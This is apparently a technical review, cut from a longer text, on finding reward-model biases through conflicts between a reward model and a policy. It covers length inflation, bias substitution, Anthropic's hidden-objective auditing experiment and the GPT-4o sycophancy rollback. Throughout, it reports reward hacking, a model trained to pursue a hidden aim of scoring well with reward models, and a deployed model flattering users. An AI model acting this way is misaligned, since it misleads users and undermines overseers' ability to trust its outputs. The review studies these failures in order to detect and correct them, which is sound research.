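In one example, a user asks how to groom victims of trafficking. The policy gave a high probability to a response that explains how, and the reward model penalised it. This disagreement is useful because a reward model is meant to correct the policy. In another example, a user wants to trick foreigners into fighting in a war, and the response advises telling the foreigners about the dangers and getting their consent. The reward model gave this harmless response a score of −3.69. Neither model had trained on that category of harm.

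PACS can be equally high in both cases. Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often come from shared ignorance, but only outside feedback can establish which case applies to a given conflict.

### Two alignment experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. In both experiments, the policy was Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and the reward model started from the 1-billion-parameter version.

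They made the reward model flawed by limiting its training data. For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 82,000 response pairs labeled for which response is safer, covering 19 categories of harm. The policy trained on seven categories and the reward model on eight, sharing one, so several categories were new to both. For helpfulness, they used Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy trained on 30% of it and the reward model on a separate 30%, apart from a 10% overlap in prompts.

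The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. Either a stronger reward model with 7 billion parameters or GPT-4o gave feedback on the conflicts. No human raters did, despite the method's name, Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling. The researchers did not limit the amount of feedback or report how many pairs each threshold selected.

There were three baselines. The first trained the policy on the original flawed reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The second, RSO, sampled responses and filtered them by the flawed reward. The third collected feedback on as many randomly chosen pairs as there were conflicts. The table shows the results at the highest threshold for each task, as scored by the stronger reward model.

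| Training | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random pairs, feedback from the stronger reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflicts, feedback from the stronger reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random pairs, feedback from GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Conflicts, feedback from GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

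Feedback on conflicting pairs improved results more than feedback on random pairs in all 12 comparisons, both here and at the lower thresholds. But feedback on random pairs already produced 55–75% of the improvement over PPO, so most of the benefit came from having better feedback, and a smaller part from choosing which pairs to get feedback on.

When the stronger reward model supplies the feedback, it also scores the results of that feedback. The results with GPT-4o are more convincing because they are about as good and GPT-4o didn't do the final scoring. But the final score still comes from a reward model, which could respond to length or tone like any other.

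Liu and colleagues conclude that more extreme conflicts are more valuable, because the scores improved at the highest threshold even though it selects fewer pairs. That conclusion is in doubt because the random baseline's safety score also improved, from 2.29 to −0.64, when the threshold rose from 1.5 to 1.6, although the threshold affects only how many random pairs the baseline gets. The advantage of conflicts over random pairs did grow, from 0.7 to 2.3 points, but the unexplained 2.9-point change in the baseline suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs.

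The conflict measures also gave contradictory results after training. At the lowest safety threshold, the average PACS between the trained policy and the stronger reward model was 0.0003, which would normally indicate nearly perfect agreement, but the K-T value was 0.002, which indicates no agreement. Both values would be near zero if the trained policy gave almost the same response every time, because the responses would differ too little to rank. A low PACS after training is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved.

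### SEAM, an earlier score

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied mismatches between the policy and the reward model in *It Takes Two*. They trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on StackExchange questions and answers. Beyond a certain point, pairing a better policy with a better reward model no longer improved the result of RLHF.

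To find out why, they asked people to compare two policies' responses to 1,000 instructions, without telling them which policy wrote which. The best reward model disagreed with the human choice on 35% or 40% of the pairs (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for random guessing. It had done well on standard preference data, so it had trouble specifically with the policies' responses. Removing the instructions on which the reward model disagreed with people improved RLHF.

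Their SEAM score estimates this mismatch without human labels. For each prompt $x$ with a good reference answer $y^{*}$, they collect 30 answers $y_i$ that should be worse, and compute

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\max\{\,r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^{*}),\ 0\,\}$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy would write the answer that triggers the reward model's mistake, and the second is the size of that mistake. The worse answers came from GPT-4, from the reference answers to similar questions, or from an adversarial attack that changes words until the reward model gives a higher score.

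The version with GPT-4's answers worked best and the adversarial one worst. The policy gave tokens in GPT-4's answers a typical probability of about 16%, compared with roughly 0.01% for tokens in the adversarial answers. The attack reliably fooled the reward model, but it used text the policy would almost never produce.

Dropping the worst-scoring 20% of prompts improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while dropping a random 20% made no significant difference. Creating extra training data for the worst-scoring prompts gave a 4% advantage over standard augmentation. To keep long answers from looking improbable, Lu and colleagues replaced the probability in the score calculation with the log-probability per token, which is always negative. If they put this number straight into the formula, a mistake on an improbable answer worsens the score more than the same mistake on a probable one, which is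 the opposite of the intended effect.

SEAM and PACS detect different errors. If the reward model overrates a bad answer that the policy writes often, the two models agree and PACS is low. SEAM can still detect the error because it uses answers whose relative quality is already known, but someone has to supply those answers.

SEAM's filter discards the flagged cases, while Liu and colleagues send them for feedback. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies disagreement among language-model judges, warns that a filter like SEAM's could discard cases where only one judge spotted a safety problem. It could also discard cases where the reward model is right and the policy is wrong.

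### When length causes the conflict

PACS uses the log-probability of the whole response. Every additional token makes this number lower, so a longer response nearly always looks less likely. Here are four invented responses to one prompt:

| Tokens | Reward | Log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −1.00 | −50 |
| 100 | 2 | −1.10 | −110 |
| 150 | 3 | −0.90 | −135 |
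| 200 | 4 | −0.95 | −190 |

Ranking the responses by the policy's total log-probability reverses the reward model's order. All six pairs conflict, the K-T value is −1 and the average PACS is 1.71. If the responses are ranked by log-probability per token instead, only two pairs conflict (the first two responses and the last two), the K-T value is 0.33 and the average PACS is 0.95. The prompt would therefore pass a PACS threshold of 1.6 only when total log-probability is used.

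A set built from total log-probabilities will therefore be full of long responses with high rewards, whether or not they are better answers. It will also tend to miss a bias against length, which several newer reward models have in mathematics. With that bias, short responses get both high rewards and high total log-probabilities, so the reward model and the policy appear to agree.

Dividing by the number of tokens, as SEAM does, removes the automatic penalty. It can also favour padding, because stock phrases are easy to predict and raise the average. Fein and colleagues used a more careful measure in their study of language-model styles. They divided the log-probability by the number of bytes, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers, and then subtracted the median of the same quantity over a panel $\mathcal{P}$ of other language models:

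$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \in \mathcal{P},\, p \neq m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A stock phrase is predictable for every model, so its effect largely cancels. The remainder measures how much more natural the response is for model $m$ than for the others. Fein and colleagues computed this for ten language models and 4,800 responses, but did not use it to build a disagreement set.

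### Conflict without an error

Conflict can also appear when the reward is exactly right. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied text sampled from a policy after RLHF. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ gives

$$\log \pi^{*}(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The average of the left-hand side is almost constant across large samples from $\pi^{*}$. If one sample has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the original model must be lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, an average reward that is 0.5 higher goes with an average log-probability that is 5 lower.

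The trade-off applies to averages over whole samples. Within one sample, responses with higher rewards can still be more probable, as Tan and colleagues observed in their experiments. If the responses come from a trained policy and the probabilities from the original one, the training may have created some of the conflicts. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the same policy for both.

Low probability also doesn't reliably indicate low quality. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's ratings of a text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell. The most predictable text is often dull or repetitive, so a reward model that gives it a low score may be right.

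### Using the set to find confounds

Liu and colleagues use conflicts to choose training data, not to discover which surface features a reward model favours. To use the set of conflicts as a test for confounds, researchers could compare how often each feature occurs in the set and in the remaining responses, and have people judge a sample without seeing the scores. Nobody appears to have done either on a reward-policy disagreement set, but researchers have tried each on other material.

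| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Sample responses and compute conflict scores | Tested by Liu and colleagues |
| Retrain on feedback about the conflicts | Tested by Liu and colleagues, with feedback from models |
| Compare feature rates inside and outside the set | Proposal. Fein and colleagues rated hedging where two versions of a reward model disagreed, and Revel and colleagues related text features to disagreement with annotators. |
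| Have people judge a sample blind | Proposal. Lu and colleagues did this for pairs of responses they had not selected for conflict. |

Comparing feature rates requires care because the set contains unlikely responses by construction. For example, a policy might rarely open with a compliment while the reward model ignores compliments entirely. The table shows the share of responses with a compliment in four groups of equal size.

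| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely response | 60% | 60% |
| Likely response | 20% | 20% |

Responses with high rewards and low probabilities contain compliments 60% of the time, compared with 33% for the other three groups combined. This gap reflects what the policy tends to produce rather than a reward model preference for compliments, because equally unlikely responses with low rewards, also in the top row, contain compliments just as often.

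Even a real difference doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. Revel and colleagues found that training lowered the reward for eloquence in the responses annotators preferred, but eloquence in those responses was associated with fewer disagreements between the reward model and the annotators.

For the blind judgements, raters could compare each flagged response with a lower-scoring response to the same prompt. Suppose they prefer the flagged response in 70% of pairs when it has no compliment, but in only 45% when it has one. The reward model scores the flagged response higher in every pair, so the compliment probably raises the score by more than human preferences justify. Deleting the compliment and scoring the response again would measure directly how much the compliment adds to the score.

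GPT-4o could do this labelling more cheaply, but its own preferences might affect the result. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a link between length and sycophancy that reverses direction when human and language-model judges disagree. In a study of surface features, people have to do at least part of the labelling.

### When both models have the same bias

The main objection to this approach is that it can miss biases the policy and the reward model share. If both favour long answers, a padded answer gets a high reward and a high probability per token, so its PACS is close to zero and it never enters the set. A positive reward tilt would be equally hard to detect if the policy already tends to agree with users.

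The reward model and the policy are likely to share biases because they often learn from the same sources. *BA-DPO* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It splits each annotator's bias into a part common to all annotators and a personal deviation. If three annotators overrate long answers by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points, the common part is 0.5 and the deviations are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The policy can't reproduce the deviations because it isn't given the annotator's identity. The common part depends only on the prompt and the response, so the policy can learn it as if it were quality, and so can a reward model trained on the same annotators. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

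The reward model and the policy can also share preferences because they share a base model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some preferences from their base models. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if the reward model favours the style of the shared base model. They also mention earlier evidence that RLHF works better when the two share a base, and suggest that familiar style may explain part of this advantage. A developer who uses a shared base to improve training would also make the disagreement set less informative.

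Liu and colleagues assume that the base policy is already strong and trustworthy, so that its disagreement with a weaker reward model is worth investigating. In their safety experiment, this is partly true by design, because the policy had trained on categories of harm that the reward model had not seen. But the same policy gave a high probability to the advice on grooming victims, so it was trustworthy only on some topics. The assumption is weaker still for surface features, because a policy usually learns to answer questions from long, polite and confident examples, and its probabilities will reflect those traits. Both models in the experiments also came from the Pythia family, so any preference they both inherited from pretraining would not have shown up as a conflict.

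Comparing the reward model with outside judges avoids some of these shared biases. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tracked the same prompts through the training of policies about the size of GPT-2, looking for cases where the learned reward rose while a Claude model's rating of helpfulness fell. This happened in 37 of 256 steps between checkpoints under the most aggressive training. In 3 of 12 training settings, the divergence appeared on individual prompts but not in the averages, which is a good reason to compute disagreement for each prompt. The judges are also an imperfect standard, since the ratings from Claude and an OpenAI model moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of cases under the same aggressive training.

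A developer can also use probabilities from a policy in a different model family, or ask people to judge a random sample of the responses on which the two models agree. If the judges find no errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate among responses on which the models agree is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, whereas finding no disagreements between the models gives no such bound.

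## Whether the tests predict what optimisation does

The tests described so far score responses that exist before training begins, but training changes the policy, which then writes responses that were not in the test set. For example, a reward model might show no length bias among answers of 50 to 300 words but give a bonus to answers of 900 words. That bonus does no harm until the policy starts writing answers that long.

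*Reward Bias Substitution* calls the source of the test responses the audit distribution and the source of the trained policy's responses the policy-induced distribution. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues explain why the two diverge. Early in training, responses with high rewards are usually good. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and surface features can dominate the scores of those outputs.

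### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Several studies have checked whether reward models with better benchmark scores produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that benchmark scores tracked results from best-of-N sampling well but correlated only weakly with those from PPO training. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The difference makes sense because best-of-N chooses among responses the policy already writes, while PPO changes what it writes. Results after PPO also dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt.

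In the most systematic study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the outcome of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. In another cited study, Ivison and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. But the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so their order may be due to chance.

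*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better response. The models' accuracy on a preference benchmark correlated at only 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies, while a stricter score that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.947. All the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely. The stricter score can't be used for scalar reward models, because they give no reasons to check.

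Benchmark accuracy therefore predicts the outcome of training moderately well. However, these studies compare overall quality, and a test for one surface feature could be a better or worse predictor. Length is the feature that has been studied the longest.

### What happened to length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). To find out how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, they sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared the average reward before and after training within each group, where length could not explain any gain.

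They also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. The last two columns give each trained policy's win rate against the untrained one.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
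| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, it was 15%. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them.

A preference for long answers among the judges, a simulated panel built on OpenAI models, does not fully explain the results in the last column. The policy trained with the length rule on WebGPT averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight untrained answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The experiment does show that the learned reward models achieved little that a crude rule could not.

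Attempts to stop answers from growing longer had limited success. A stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and other changes to PPO often produced shorter answers than standard PPO, but the answers were always longer than before training, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. Balancing the WebGPT preference pairs by length reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the same balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

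Outputs kept getting longer with newer models and algorithms. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained models that reason before answering. Without a length penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, both in RLHF and in training where a program checks the answers.

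Li and colleagues also explain why subtracting a length penalty can backfire. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are worthless and score 0. The penalty then makes the shortest answer the best of the group. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so this trivial difference trains the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality would. Brevity becomes a way to earn reward without solving the task. Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

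$$\hat r = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An answer with reward 0 stays at 0 however short it is. In the paper's experiments, this method kept the reward gains of ordinary GRPO with far fewer tokens. The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but many Bradley-Terry reward models give negative scores, and the method would then favour longer answers. For example, if two answers both score −4, a shorter one with a factor of 0.5 would get −2, while a longer one with a factor of 0.25 would get −1.

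Another approach is to keep updating the reward model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learned a reward from expert answers and compared a frozen version with one refitted during training. The distance between the length distributions of the policy's answers and the experts' answers ended up at about 950–990 tokens with the frozen reward and 130–170 tokens with refitting. The policy trained with refitting also won 84.2% of direct comparisons. Refitting helps because the reward model learns from the policy's current responses. Its scores can still correlate with length afterwards, and the experiment covers only the exploitation of length.

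### When correcting one feature shifts another

A correction that stops length growth may still make the policy worse, because surface features are correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* sorts the possible outcomes by whether another surface feature changed in the optimised policy's responses and whether the true reward (actual quality) rose or fell.

| True reward | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature shifted |
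|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A simple model shows when each outcome occurs. Let $\ell$, $c$ and $q$ be an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the untrained policy. Quality alone determines the true reward $wq$, but the reward model computes

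$$r = a\,\ell + b\,c + w\,q$$

In the untrained policy's answers, length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the three features follow a normal distribution, the optimal RLHF policy shifts their averages by the correlation matrix times $(a,b,w)/\beta$. Removing the length term $a\ell$ from the reward therefore changes the averages as follows:

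$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true reward}} = -\frac{\sigma\,a\,w}{\beta}$$

Confidence shifts whenever the reward model has a length bias and length correlates with confidence. The true reward does not rise if the bias favours long answers and those answers are at least as good as short ones. Together, these are the conditions for substitution.

Suppose $a = b = w = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Longer answers hedge more, so $\rho = -0.5$, and they are slightly better, so $\sigma = 0.2$.

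| Average after optimisation | With the length bias | Length bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Confidence | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Quality | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both columns. Before the correction, the length bonus made answers less confident because it favoured longer answers, which also contained more hedges. Removing the bonus lets the reward for confidence take full effect.

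Under the definition, a shift in either direction counts as substitution. If longer answers were more confident instead, with $\rho = 0.5$, removing the length bias would reduce confidence from +3.0 to +2.0. That would still be substitution even though the second bias has become weaker, so a report of substitution should include the direction in which the other feature moved.

Now suppose a different untrained policy, with $\rho = 0$ and $\sigma = -0.2$. The same correction to the same reward model leaves confidence unchanged and raises quality from 1.6 to 2.0, so the mitigation succeeds. A fixed set of test responses gives the same result in both cases, because the responses and the reward model have not changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this more generally. It constructs four policies for which the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection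 respectively. Every possible score on the fixed test set is identical across the four, even a score that uses the true reward.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how often a fixed test misleads in practice. Its companion theorem is that measuring every surface feature and the true reward in the optimised policies is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The harder problem is that nobody can measure the true reward directly or list every surface feature.

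The gap is smaller if the test responses come from the policy that the developer is about to train, because the correlations $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are then visible in the test set. The developer could use Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula to estimate the direction of each shift before training, though the estimates would be less reliable under strong optimisation.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

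*Reward Bias Substitution* also shows substitution in real training runs. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork model. Each run used GRPO for 600 steps with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and each penalty was tested in four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
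| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the damage.

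The evidence that optimisation pressure shifted to confidence is less direct. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. Most of the growing gap between them therefore comes from the lower accuracy, which could be a direct effect of writing shorter answers. The penalty was also fixed rather than estimated from the reward model's actual length bias, so it may have been far too strong. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, so the policy trained without a penalty had little room to write longer answers. Another run that shortened answers in some other way would help to separate these explanations.

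Published corrections can fail in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested the older length correction by Huang and colleagues with best-of-N sampling. The correction looked successful judging by the pooled correlation with length, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one of the five reward models.

### Why length, agreement and confidence are coupled

Hedges make answers longer, so a length penalty favours dropping them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give higher scores to answers without hedges. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty and raise its score by deleting "I'm not sure, but".

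Responses that agree with the user tend to be shorter, because a response that contradicts the user usually has to explain why. *Reward Bias Substitution* measured this in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), or roughly 20 words, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked the models separately for a one-word verdict, the link with length was too weak to distinguish from zero.

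Shapira and colleagues acknowledged that agreeing responses may also be less hedged than corrections. A penalty on length might then favour short, confident endorsements over longer, more careful corrections.

This did not happen in the GRPO experiment, where the policy's tendency to change its answers to suit the user did not shift significantly. A correlation between two features in existing responses is a reason to measure both after training, but it doesn't guarantee that both will change. The experiment tested one policy and one reward model, and the Reddit result suggests the link with length is stronger in open-ended advice than in short verdicts.

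The coupling is a good reason to test these features together. A developer who tests only length before and after a correction will miss a rise in confidence. Repeating all the tests after each correction would reveal it, provided the new test responses come from the optimised policy.

### What developers should report

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none gave enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported an improvement in the optimised policy but did not track a stated set of other surface features, and thirteen did not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence after optimisation.

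The paper's main recommendations are practical:

- Run the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.
- Repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Measure correlations among responses to the same prompt, because that is where the optimiser makes its choices.
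- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since a change in scale alters the optimisation pressure.
- Judge quality with a method that does not share the reward model's criteria.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength means that the full correction overshot. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed useful information.

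These checks take more compute than scoring a fixed dataset, although best-of-N needs no training. They also cover only the features on the list. The paper recommends claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" rather than no substitution at all.

### A policy that acts on beliefs about reward models

A policy can also exploit biases that its developers never rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases, and it exploited those five as well. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever the documents described as scoring highly with reward models, rather than just a list of habits.

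Testing a reward model for surface features can't detect this behaviour, because the policy learned it from reading about reward models, whether or not any real reward model had the bias. The result also means that a policy's behaviour on the features a developer has trained may extend to features the developer has never tested.

Anthropic then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, wrote prompts to elicit the objective, and searched the training data, which contained the documents about biases. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

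The researchers built this model to have a hidden objective, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces one. The successful teams also had access to the model that outsiders rarely get. Anyone who tests a commercial model through its public interface has only the kind of access the fourth team had.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back is the best-documented case of a deployed model becoming sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,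 reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. It also noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

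OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | The metrics didn't show sycophancy in enough detail. |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model felt slightly off | They didn't identify sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results. |

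The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, so the test partly measured the approval that the update had trained the model to get. A disagreement set has the same problem when the reward model and the policy share a bias.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

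The OpenAI case shows that changes that look good individually can produce a sycophantic model when combined, and that standard checks can fail to stop its release. A single case can't show how common such failures are, and this one doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no training run with the new reward signal removed. It also did not release reward scores for agreeing and correcting responses, so outsiders can't tell whether comparing those scores before training would have given a warning.
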